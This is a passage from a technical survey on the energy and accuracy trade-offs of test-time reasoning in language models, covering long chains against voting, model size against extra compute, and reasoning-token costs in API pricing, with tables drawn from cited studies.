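A gain of five points for five times as many tokens scores 1, which they treat as break-even. AIME 2025 had the highest average score. LiveCodeBench and IFBench, which tests following detailed instructions, also averaged above 1. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond averaged much lower. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 scored 8.0 on AIME 2025, 3.3 on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro.

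Wani and colleagues attribute the pattern to task structure, because questions that depend on recall gain little however hard they are. This explains MMLU-Pro better than GPQA Diamond, where longer budgets have helped weaker models a lot. Strong recent models already answer most GPQA questions without long reasoning, so they have less to gain. The score also counts tokens, not joules. On a busy server, a score based on energy would be lower for the longest chains.

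For programming, *Towards Green AI* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) reports energy in joules for ten small models run on a single NVIDIA A10 GPU. On HumanEval, it compared a direct request, with a limit of 300 tokens, to a request to reason step by step, with a limit of 2,000. On 50 multiple-choice questions about a code repository from the LongBench benchmark, it compared a limit of 10 tokens to a limit of 300, which left room for an explanation.

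| Model | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, step by step | Repository, 10 tokens | Repository, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 34%, 1,082 J | 26%, 10,069 J | 6%, 258 J | 6%, 2,582 J |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69%, 575 J | 74%, 576 J | 34%, 188 J | 36%, 1,661 J |
| Deepseek-Coder-6.7B | 61%, 1,567 J | 56%, 11,338 J | 14%, 265 J | 16%, 2,579 J |
| CodeGemma-7B | 54%, 553 J | 53%, 654 J | 20%, 270 J | 24%, 870 J |
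| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 45%, 805 J | 42%, 823 J | 4%, 230 J | 2%, 1,834 J |
| NextCoder-7B | 40%, 831 J | 63%, 1,780 J | 34%, 187 J | 32%, 708 J |
| Phi3.5-4B | 70%, 670 J | 68%, 1,144 J | 14%, 170 J | 18%, 1,450 J |
| Phi4-4B | 75%, 560 J | 75%, 976 J | 16%, 111 J | 16%, 768 J |
| Qwen3-4B | 40%, 1,508 J | 76%, 9,853 J | 22%, 144 J | 22%, 1,812 J |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63%, 1,021 J | 69%, 334 J | 22%, 100 J | 26%, 1,218 J |

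On HumanEval, the request to reason raised accuracy for four models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged. Average energy rose about fourfold. Average accuracy rose five points, mostly because Qwen3-4B gained 36. With a direct request and a limit of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 68%, so 28 of those 36 points came from giving it enough tokens to finish, not from the request to reason.

Much of the extra text was test cases, usage examples or blank space rather than reasoning. Solovyeva and Castor found that CodeLlama-7B, Deepseek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen3-4B often wrote a complete function and then kept generating such text until they reached the token limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Deepseek-Coder-6.7B used seven times as much energy and its accuracy fell by five points.

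The return was even poorer on the repository questions. Explanations used 3 to 13 times as much energy and raised accuracy by at most four points, or two questions out of 50. Solovyeva and Castor write that most models improved, but in their figures five improved, two got worse and three stayed the same. All ten models did badly on these questions, so a stronger model might benefit more.

Reasoning also adds little when a task mainly requires output in a fixed format. *SmartIntent* (2026) describes a system that turns requests into structured commands for controlling a building. Without reasoning, the system's own model already produced valid commands 96% to 98% of the time. Reasoning raised that rate by 0.8 points on ordinary requests and used 152% more energy. Another model in the test, Qwen3.5-4B, produced valid commands 19.1 points less often with reasoning on. A command counted as valid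 if it had the right format, so the test could have missed improvements in choosing the right command.

Yang and Armour found that reasoning raised the energy per right answer on most kinds of question. On their benchmarks other than AIME, the median across configurations was 1.7 to 4.5 times as high with reasoning as without. Among those benchmarks, the median was lowest on IFEval, at 0.12 watt-hours, and highest on LiveCodeBench, at 5.9. Energy per right answer, like accuracy per joule, favours short answers.

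## For the same number of tokens, is one long chain better than several short ones?

One long chain is usually more accurate, especially when the short chains are too short to finish. In one test with equal token limits, sequential reasoning beat a vote over independent chains in 43 of 45 comparisons. But by one estimate for a busy server, a chain of 12,288 tokens uses 2.3 times as much energy as three chains of 4,096, and it takes about three times as long. The long chain's accuracy lead here is 7.6 points at equal tokens but fewer than two at similar energy.

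### Why total tokens have to match

A vote over eight chains uses about eight times as many tokens as one chain, so the vote could be more accurate only because it uses more computation. A fair test gives both methods the same total, such as 12,000 tokens in one chain or in three chains of 4,000. The methods would still differ because the short chains are independent, each has less text in its context, and the vote needs a rule for choosing among their answers.

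Matching the totals is difficult because a model may not use the budget it gets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one model working alone with groups of agents on the same thinking budget. It tests Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With a budget of 100 tokens, a sequence of agents scored 46.2% and the lone model 33.3%, but the agents wrote 527 visible words and the lone model wrote 138. With budgets of 1,000 tokens or more, the lone model led by 0.6 to 4.4 points. With a budget of 10,000, its counted reasoning came to only 1,267 tokens.

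### Equal numbers of answers

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, matched the number of answers instead of the number of tokens. In one arm, the model answered several times independently. In the other, it answered repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and the last answer counted. They tested reasoning models (Qwen3, DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen, and Gemini 2.5) on AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For the independent arm, the final answer was the majority vote in mathematics and the program that passed the most tests in code.

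Independent answers won on both tasks. Gu and colleagues tested three possible reasons.

- **The selection step.** A majority vote over the sequential answers did not raise their accuracy on AIME. Even a perfect selector, which finds a right answer whenever there is one, did not close the gap. On code, choosing the best program from the sequence helped, because some sequences had replaced a right program with a wrong one, but independent sampling stayed ahead.
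- **The longer context.** Gu and colleagues put unrelated code in front of the programming questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% with none and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length alone did no harm.
- **Less exploration.** The evidence favoured this explanation. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when independent and 0.96 when sequential. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same working. The right answer was 735.

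Qwen3-14B's internal activity also fits the third explanation. As the model generated a new answer, some of its attention heads focused on matching passages in its earlier answers, whether those were right or wrong. Detailed feedback reduced the problem. When the software reported errors from all the tests, including hidden ones that are rarely available in practice, sequential answers caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one.

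This experiment does not show which method is better at equal tokens. The models reasoned less once they could see earlier answers, in some cases averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens by the eighth answer. The independent arm therefore used more computation, which may explain part of its lead.

### Equal token limits

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with the same token limit for both methods. They ran three, six or nine chains of up to 4,096 tokens each, either independently or in sequence. In the sequential runs, each step received all the earlier reasoning and a prompt such as "Wait, continue your analysis", so the steps together resembled one long chain.

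The sequential arm tied once and lost once, by half a point. Its average lead varied a lot between models and benchmarks.

| Models | Average lead on AIME (points) | Average lead on GPQA Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi-K2, instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 1.6 |

The token limit probably explains much of the lead that sequential reasoning has over independent chains for Qwen on AIME. Even with reasoning off, the model in *Where Does the Energy Go?* needed about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem. An independent chain that stops at 4,096 tokens may contain no answer, but a sequential step can continue from where the previous one stopped. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 23.3% with three independent chains and 50.0% with three sequential steps. With six of each, it scored 30.0% and 76.7%.

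The voting rule matters much less than whether the model reasons sequentially or in independent chains. Sharma and Chopra propose giving more weight to chains with lower average token entropy. For Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024, six sequential steps scored 83.3% with this rule and 76.7% with a plain majority vote, while six independent chains scored 40.0%.

In a separate test, Sharma and Chopra forced Qwen3-30B to use its whole token budget on GPQA Diamond. With 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, sequential reasoning led by 6.6 to 8.9 points, or about 13 to 18 questions. In the main experiment, which covers larger budgets, the lead shrank from 7.6 points at 12,288 tokens to 2.1 points at both 24,576 and 36,864.

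### Short solutions and interrupted ones

A short chain can be a complete short solution or a longer chain that the software cut off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* tests both with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In one mode the model reasons normally, and in the other the software fills the reasoning block with a sentence saying that thinking is finished, so the model writes its solution directly. The software forces an answer at the same token count in both modes.

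Below about 3,000 tokens, direct solutions were more accurate on most of the benchmarks. On AMC 2023, an easier mathematics contest than AIME, they scored 51.3% with 700 tokens, while interrupted reasoning scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was better for a single answer.

With two or more answers per problem, direct solutions were ahead at every budget. But that comparison uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of *n* stored answers to a problem are right, then

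pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If 8 of 64 answers are right, eight random draws include a right one 68% of the time. A majority vote over those eight would usually fail if the wrong answers agreed with one another. Pass@k therefore describes what a system can achieve with a perfect checker. Formal proofs have such a checker because software can verify them. On these proofs, generating many direct solutions used a quarter of the tokens of normal reasoning.

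Interrupted chains also explain a result in *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026), which tests small models on multiple-choice questions about images. Raising the limit per chain from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens added 3.7 points, while going from 8 to 16 chains added 0.15, though either change at most doubles the tokens. The 1,000-token limit had cut off many chains before they gave an answer letter.

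Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, compared ways of dividing the same total number of tokens among chains. They generated 128 chains per problem with small Qwen3 models, forced an answer every 500 tokens, and calculated the accuracy of votes over different numbers and lengths of chains. For Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024, with totals from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, accuracy depended substantially on how the total was divided. It did not rise steadily with either the number of chains or their length, so neither one long chain nor many short ones is a safe default.

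On very hard problems, length can matter more than the number of attempts. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tests 4-billion-parameter models on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model reasons for a stretch, summarises its progress and continues from the summary. It did significantly better with 256,000 tokens in sequence than with a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each.

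### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different versions of the question.

| Study | Models | What was equal | How the longer reasoning arose | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Reasoning models | Number of answers | The model answered again after seeing earlier answers | Independent answers |
| Sharma and Chopra | Three instruction-tuned, two reasoning | Token limit | A prompt told the model to continue | Sequential reasoning |
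| *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* | Reasoning model | Tokens per answer | The model reasoned normally | Direct solutions below about 3,000 tokens, normal reasoning above that for a single answer |
| *Reasoning Cache* | Small models, one trained for the method | Total tokens | The model continued from its own summaries | Sequential reasoning |

Model type probably matters because a reasoning model already checks its work before it answers. Gu and colleagues found that asking it to answer again often produces the same solution. An instruction-tuned model usually stops sooner, so prompting it to continue can add checking it had not done. The largest gains in Sharma and Chopra's test went to instruction-tuned models. However, the Qwen models could also have gained from having room to finish, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

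The token budget matters because each independent chain needs enough tokens to reach an answer. Beyond that, extra length adds less, and a vote can remove some of the remaining errors. How the final answer is chosen matters most when a reliable checker is available, because independent answers vary more, which gives the checker a better chance of finding a right one.

### From tokens to joules

The GPQA Diamond results for Qwen3-30B give accuracies at equal token counts. The SIMPLE law, used here to estimate energy, does not cover mixture-of-experts models like Qwen3-30B, so the energies below are for Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in. They assume a 300-token prompt and chains that use all 4,096 tokens.

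| Total tokens | Independent chains: accuracy (%) | Independent chains: energy (J) | Sequential: accuracy (%) | Sequential: energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 57.6 | 1,300 | 65.2 | 3,010 |
| 24,576 | 63.6 | 2,610 | 65.7 | 11,160 |
| 36,864 | 64.1 | 3,910 | 66.2 | 24,470 |

At 12,288 tokens, one long chain is 7.6 points more accurate than three independent chains but uses 2.3 times as much energy. Running six independent chains would use a similar amount of energy to the long chain and cut its lead to 1.6 points, or about three questions out of 198. Extending the long chain from 12,288 to 36,864 tokens adds one point of accuracy and uses eight times as much energy.

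The sequential figures extrapolate beyond the law's data, and the ratios overstate the difference if the chains finished early. However, the table assumes that the server keeps the cache between steps. If it had to process the earlier reasoning again at each step, the three-step sequence would use about 230 joules more. Similarly, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues that text a model reads from earlier or parallel attempts should count against the same token budget as new reasoning, because reading many messages leaves little room to reason.

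The law also shows when splitting a chain saves energy. Let *N* be the total number of tokens, *n* the number of independent chains and *P* the prompt length. Write *a* for the energy to process one prompt token, which is θ₁*d*²*L* in the law, and *b* for the extra energy that each earlier token adds to a new one, which is θ₂*dLR*. Then

energy of one chain − energy of *n* chains = (*n* − 1) × [*bN*²/(2*n*) − *aP*]

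The first term in the brackets is the energy saved by reading shorter caches, and the second is the energy used to process the prompt again. Splitting saves energy if each chain is longer than *N**/√*n*, where *N** is the output length with the lowest energy per token. For three chains of Llama 3.1 8B, this threshold is about 320 tokens with a 300-token prompt and 4,900 tokens with a 68,000-token prompt. If the server processes the prompt only once, the second term is zero, and splitting always saves energy under the law.

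The penalty for long chains shrinks on a lightly loaded GPU. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, provide a formula for estimating by how much, based on three dense models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B on one GPU, they fitted

energy per token (J) = 0.0123 + 0.1194*q*_w + 0.1801*q*_KV + 139.56τ

Here *q*_w is each token's share of the parameters that the GPU reads, *q*_KV is the cache that it reads and writes for the token, and τ is the time per token in seconds. Both *q*_w and *q*_KV are in gigabytes. In new tests, the formula's predictions were within 2.3% of the measured averages.

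A chain of 12,288 tokens has a larger cache on average than one of 4,096, which adds about 0.04 joules per token through *q*_KV. This is small with four requests on the GPU, when reading the parameters adds about 0.42 joules per token. With 32 requests, reading the parameters adds only about 0.05 joules per token, so the larger cache adds nearly as much. A larger cache can also slow generation, which adds energy through τ.

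Long chains can also cross limits in the serving software. With 12 requests on the GPU, Niu and colleagues measured 0.323 joules per token when the text averaged 6,144 tokens, 0.609 at 10,240 and 0.638 at 14,336. The software was set up to run efficiently only up to 8,192 tokens, and it appears to have switched to a slower mode beyond that.

Solovyeva and Castor found a much smaller rise in their tests of programming models. With answers of up to 2,000 tokens, the last token used about 20% more energy than the first for CodeLlama-7B and Deepseek-Coder-6.7B. The SIMPLE law would predict roughly a sixfold rise for a model of CodeLlama-7B's shape with a 200-token prompt. Light load probably explains much of the difference.

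Summaries could remove most of the energy penalty for long reasoning. In the method *Reasoning Cache* tests, the model reasons in stretches and begins each new one from a summary instead of the full text, so the cache shrinks each time. If each stretch is as long as one chain in a vote and the summaries are short, this method and voting should use similar energy for the same total number of tokens.

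### Waiting time

A server can generate independent chains at the same time, so the user waits only for the longest one, but it has to generate the tokens of a single chain in order. At 50 tokens per second per chain, three chains of 4,096 tokens would take about 82 seconds if they ran together, and one chain of 12,288 tokens would take about four minutes.

Zheng and colleagues use total tokens to measure compute and the tokens in the longest chain to measure waiting time. For votes over 64 chains with Qwen3-1.7B on three mathematics contests, the total averaged 1.07 million tokens per problem, and the longest chain averaged 31,300. At 50 tokens per second for each chain, generating the chains in parallel would take about ten minutes, while generating them one after another would take almost six hours. The average chain had only about 16,700 tokens, so waiting for the longest one nearly doubled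 the time.

Voting is faster only if the GPU has enough memory to run all the chains at once, because otherwise some have to queue. When there is room, short direct answers can save a lot of time. On the mathematics problems of OlympiadBench, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* reports that sampling many direct solutions and choosing one by the model's confidence was more accurate than normal reasoning and took about a ninth of the time.

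## Is a larger model cheaper than extra compute on a small one?

A larger model is usually a better use of energy than extra compute on a small one for knowledge questions, and also when the small model has not been trained in long reasoning. In one test on MMLU, an 8-billion-parameter model answering directly used about 1.5 times the energy of a 1-billion-parameter model and was 28 points more accurate. Neither voting nor step-by-step prompting brought the small model close to that accuracy.

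Small models do best on mathematics and hard programming when they have been trained to reason at length and the larger model has not. If both have been trained this way, the larger one often reaches the same accuracy with less energy.

### One billion parameters against eight billion

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao compared the two options in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, first presented at a workshop in 2025. They sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into eight fields and gave the questions to Llama 3.2 1B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Both models answered with a single token, the letter A, B, C or D.

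They then tried to improve the small model in two ways, either by taking the most common of up to 16 answers or by prompting it to reason in up to five steps and 512 tokens. All runs used an NVIDIA L40S data-centre GPU and handled one request at a time. The table gives accuracy, and energy as a multiple of what the small model used to answer directly.

| Field | 1B, direct | 1B, vote | 1B, step by step | 8B, direct |
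|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 38% | 39%, 2.2× | 43%, 140× | 56%, 1.4× |
| Economics | 40% | 42%, 2.8× | 42%, 133× | 62%, 1.7× |
| Engineering | 37% | 44%, 1.7× | 43%, 123× | 75%, 1.4× |
| Health | 50% | 54%, 2.1× | 55%, 144× | 78%, 1.4× |
| Humanities | 44% | 46%, 2.7× | 45%, 134× | 72%, 1.6× |
| Mathematics | 11% | 11%, 1.9× | 31%, 152× | 39%, 1.4× |
| Natural sciences | 26% | 27%, 2.0× | 29%, 156× | 54%, 1.4× |
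| Sociology | 47% | 48%, 2.0× | 60%, 133× | 82%, 1.4× |

The 8B model was the most accurate in every field, and it used less energy than the small model did with either majority voting or step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over the fields, voting raised accuracy by 2 points, step-by-step reasoning by 7 and the larger model by 28.

Voting could hardly have helped, because a large vote returns the model's most likely answer, and when the answer is one token long, greedy decoding returns the same letter. The small gains probably reflect chance, or a baseline that sampled its answer instead of using greedy decoding.

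### Which of the figures to trust

Some of the relative gains that Wilhelm and colleagues report are wrong. They give the larger model's gain in mathematics as 350%, which is the ratio between the two scores. Going from 11% to 39% is a gain of about 255%. They make the same mistake with step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, reporting a gain of 281% instead of about 182%. Their text also gives the step-by-step gain in the natural sciences as 1%, while their table gives 11%.

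The small model's 11% in mathematics is suspiciously low, because random guessing among four letters would score 25%. The model may often have started its answer with something other than a letter. If so, part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning in mathematics came from giving a readable answer.

The absolute energy figures cannot be right. The table lists 74,805 to 83,532 kilojoules per field for the small model's direct answers, each a single letter. An L40S draws at most 350 watts, so it would have to run at full power for about two and a half days to use that much energy. The figures are also nearly the same for every field, although the fields contain very different numbers of questions. They may be averages in a smaller unit, since NVIDIA's library reports millijoules. A wrong unit would not affect the ratios, which are the useful part of the study.

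### Why Jin and colleagues found the opposite

On MATH-500, Jin and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was more accurate than a plain 32-billion-parameter one and used a third of the energy. Several differences between the two studies could explain this.

The length of the baseline answer explains most of the 139-fold average increase for step-by-step reasoning. A chain of several hundred tokens uses far more energy than a single-letter answer, whichever model generates it. In the mathematics tests by Jin and colleagues, the plain models already generated about 200 tokens, so a 512-token chain would have been only 2.6 times as long as their baseline. The baseline length affects the relative increase in energy from reasoning, but not which model is more accurate.

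Running one request at a time made the larger model's extra energy use look small. Under the SIMPLE law, processing a prompt should take eight times as much energy on Llama 3.1 8B as on Llama 3.2 1B, yet Wilhelm and colleagues measured only 36% to 65% more. Much of the energy in both cases was probably power that the GPU draws regardless of the model. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which measured full replies instead of single letters, found that model size had the largest effect on energy and that larger models also tended to write more.

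Even so, a busier GPU would probably not have changed the ranking. If the 8B model had used eight times the small model's energy, it would still have gained 4 points for each extra multiple of that energy. The vote gained about 2 points as measured, and step-by-step reasoning gained 0.05.

Training probably explains most of the difference in accuracy. Wilhelm and colleagues only prompted their small model to reason and cut it off at 512 tokens. The small model in the other study was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and could generate thousands of tokens. In published results, that training and the extra mathematics training before it together add nearly 30 points on competition mathematics.

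Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, support this explanation. They tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, neither with training in long reasoning, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They spent extra compute on the small model in four ways:

- majority voting
- self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer
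- debate, in which several copies of the model revise their answers after reading one another's
- mixture-of-agents, in which several copies draft answers, further layers of copies combine the drafts, and one last copy writes the final answer

The 70B model scored 64.3% with a single chain of thought. No 8B setup reached 53%, even though the largest setups used more compute than the 70B model's single chain. At equal compute, the best 8B setup was about 13 points behind.

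They also mixed the two sizes within one mixture-of-agents system, in which 15 of the 16 generations are drafts. Having a 70B model write the final answer did not make up for weak drafts from an 8B model. Accuracy was 52.9% with that arrangement and 69.6% with 70B drafts and an 8B model writing the final answer.

Wunderlich and colleagues estimated compute as running time, using formulas that count the time to read the model's parameters but not its cache. They also compressed both models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have hurt the small one more. A 13-point gap is probably too large for either problem to explain.

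The benefit of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the type of question. On the MMLU test, it added 20 points in mathematics but only 1 to 6 in six other fields, which depend more on recall. Sociology was an exception, gaining 13 points.

Jin and colleagues also compared their small model with a weak baseline, a plain 32B model that scored far below the published result for the instruction-tuned version. Against that version, the small model would not be clearly more accurate, so any advantage would depend on energy use, which neither study measured for an instruction-tuned 32B model. The case for small reasoning models is stronger on harder problems. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model scored about three times as high as GPT-4o, a much larger model without long reasoning.

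### When both models reason at length

The SIMPLE law estimates for AIME 2024 discussed earlier also let us compare two reasoning models of different sizes.

| Accuracy reached | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| About 15% | 14% for 299 J | 15% for 312 J |
| About 28% | 27% for 817 J | 28% for 586 J |
| About 40% | 38% for 1,472 J | 41% for 1,125 J |
| About 45% | 46% for 2,265 J | 44% for 1,363 J |

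Above 15% accuracy, the larger model needed less energy because it reached each accuracy level with a shorter reasoning chain. The energy figures are predictions and the two models come from different developers, so the exact differences in energy mean little.

The law also shows how many tokens a small model can generate before it loses its energy advantage. For a 200-token prompt, the next table shows how long a single chain Llama 3.2 1B can generate, or how many separate answers it can give, with the energy Llama 3.1 8B uses for one answer.

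| Length of the 8B answer (tokens) | Energy (J) | One 1B chain with the same energy (tokens) | 1B answers of the same length as the 8B one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.5 | 1,200 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 2,800 | 4.7 |
| 3,000 | 251 | 7,000 | 4.3 |

The 8B model has more than six times as many parameters as the 1B model, but the 1B model can't write six times as much for the same energy. Most of the energy for a long chain goes to reading the cache, which is only four times smaller per token for the 1B model. Because that energy grows with the square of the chain's length, the 1B model's chain can be at most about twice as long as the 8B model's when both are very long. On a lightly loaded GPU, reading the parameters takes a larger share of the energy, so this ratio is higher.

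*Kinetics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with its own way of measuring compute. It finds that below 14 billion parameters, extra compute helps more when used to run a larger model than to make more attempts with the same one. Only its 14B and 32B models used chains longer than 10,000 tokens effectively. For the 1.7B and 4B models, switching to a larger model was already better at lengths under 5,000 tokens. Earlier studies favoured small models partly because they counted arithmetic operations and left out memory reads.

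*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images as well as text, with a version eight times larger. Small models gained most from extra compute and could outperform larger ones on visual reasoning benchmarks. But on RealWorldQA, which mainly tests perception, extra compute made answers worse.

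### Reasoning costs small models relatively more

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared reasoning models with other models of similar size. It tested 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions about texts and extracting topics.

| Reasoning model | Model without reasoning | Energy, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma2 2B | 14.3 |
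| DeepSeek R1 32B | Gemma3 27B | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 1.7 |

Dalerci and colleagues attribute the trend to reasoning, which tends to make up a smaller share of the output in larger models. For Qwen3 4B the share was 88.9%, so the model generated about nine tokens in total for every token of its answer. The remaining factor of about 1.6 could come from Qwen's larger size or from longer answers.

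Three pairs are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since each pair also differs in developer and training. The energies are also estimates, which a tool called EcoLogits calculated from each model's size and number of output tokens, without counting the energy for reading the prompt. In 31 runs with hardware readings, the measured energy was typically 0.9 times the estimate, but the ratio ranged from 0.3 to 9.1. The largest errors came from long documents with short answers. These errors affect the ratios within a pair less, because both models read the same documents.

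Gemma2 2B used 0.701 watt-hours per request, which implies that Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, used about 10. Gemma2 9B, which answers directly, used 0.773 and had the fifth-best performance of all 39 models. On office tasks like these, reasoning in the 4B model took about 13 times the energy of a direct answer from the 9B model.

Returns to size diminish as well. In *MÖVE*'s summarisation test, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.780 using 57.8 watt-hours and GPT-4o Mini scored 0.770 using 2.12, although GPT-4o Mini's energy figure rests on a guess about its undisclosed size. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports the same flattening on medical questions, where the largest model tested, Qwen3-14B, was the most accurate but the last gains in accuracy were small for the energy used. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, used more energy than Llama 3.2 1B, which has about four times as many parameters.

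### The same effect in prices

Commercial developers rarely publish the size or energy use of their models, but they do publish prices. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared listed prices with final bills for eight models on nine sets of tasks. Prices don't measure energy use directly, since they also reflect hardware, profit and discounts. But bills and energy totals both depend on the amount per token and the number of tokens, so a model with a low figure for one can still have a high total because of the other.

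| Model | Listed price, input plus output ($ per million tokens) | Reasoning tokens (millions) | Total bill ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.00 | 24.2 | 768 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 34.1 | 527 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.00 | 91.9 | 1,169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.50 | 208.7 | 643 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more to run than GPT-5.2, although its listed price was 78% lower. The model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), each between two models on one set of tasks. When Chen and colleagues extended the study to 12 sets of tasks in May 2026, the share rose to 32%.

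Reasoning tokens caused most of these reversals. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of those tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both answered correctly, but Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open models use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

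The largest reversal, a factor of 28, comes from an unfair comparison between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, because Haiku ran with its reasoning turned off. On the same benchmark, the factor between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned, was 6.2. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes the broader limitation that the study ran each model at one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A model with a higher bill may also have given better answers.

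*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost and accuracy of five low-priced reasoning models given extra compute with those of Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The table shows the results on 60 competition mathematics problems. In the last method, a model reads its own three answers and picks one.

| Model and method | Right answers | Cost per problem ($) |
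|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 46 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, vote over three | 50 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three answers and a choice by the model | 52 | 0.176 |
| GLM-5, one answer | 39 | 0.175 |

GLM-5's price per output token is less than a sixth of Opus's, but a single answer from it cost more and was right much less often. DeepSeek's model with a vote also cost more than Opus and solved fewer problems. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which lowers the cost of the vote to $0.072 and of having the model choose an answer to $0.088. Both are then cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. The models use the same energy at any hour, so the change in ranking by cost comes from pricing alone.

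The result was the opposite for programming. DeepSeek's model solved 99 of 100 tasks with one answer each, at $0.013 per task. Opus solved 93 at $0.028 per task, and would have solved 99 if the test machine had included a common software library. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, Opus completed 148 and the best cheap setup completed 82.

### When each option wins

The table gives the better use of energy in each situation, as far as the evidence goes.

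| Situation | Better use of energy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The small model already gets nearly everything right | The small model, answering once | Office tasks in *MÖVE*, and programming tasks in Yang and colleagues (in dollars) |
| Knowledge questions that the small model often gets wrong | The larger model, answering directly | Wilhelm and colleagues, Wunderlich and colleagues |
| Hard mathematics, and only the small model has learned to reason at length | The small model, with long reasoning | Jin and colleagues, and DeepSeek's AIME results |
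| Hard mathematics, and both models have learned it | Usually the larger model, with a shorter chain | *Kinetics*, and the AIME estimates above |
| The larger model does not fit in memory | The small model, with longer reasoning | *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* |

The last row comes from *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), which tests models on logic programs. Within a model family, larger models scored higher with reasoning chains of almost the same length, and among models of equal size, those with longer chains scored higher. The paper therefore recommends longer reasoning when GPU memory is short and a larger model otherwise. It counted tokens, though, and a larger model uses more energy per token.

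Memory also affects energy directly. The 32B models that Jin and colleagues tested needed two GPUs, and on LiveCodeBench the 32B reasoning model used 1.74 times as much energy as the 14B one and was 7.8 points more accurate. Larger models were not always more accurate, since the plain 14B model scored lower on programming than the plain 7B one.

A system can choose a model size for each question. Jin and colleagues calculated how much energy this would save if a perfect selector, given each question's difficulty, sent it to the most efficient suitable model. Compared with using the largest reasoning model throughout, energy use fell from 2.03 to 1.75 kilowatt-hours on LiveCodeBench (14%) and from 2.20 to 1.75 on MATH-500 (20%). A real selector would save less, because it has to estimate the difficulty and would sometimes send a hard question to a model that is too small.

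## Can a system stop when more compute would no longer help?

A system can do this to some extent. A vote can stop early with almost no loss of accuracy, because the leading answer is often unlikely to change after the first few samples. Stopping a single chain of reasoning is harder, and current methods save much less compute than stopping at the ideal point would. Most studies measure savings in tokens rather than energy. On a GPU with spare capacity, generating samples one at a time can use more energy than running the whole vote at once, even if it uses fewer tokens.

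A stopping rule only has to detect that more computation would leave the answer unchanged. The gates that Bahuguna tested had to beat the full vote, which is harder because it requires telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Stopping a vote early

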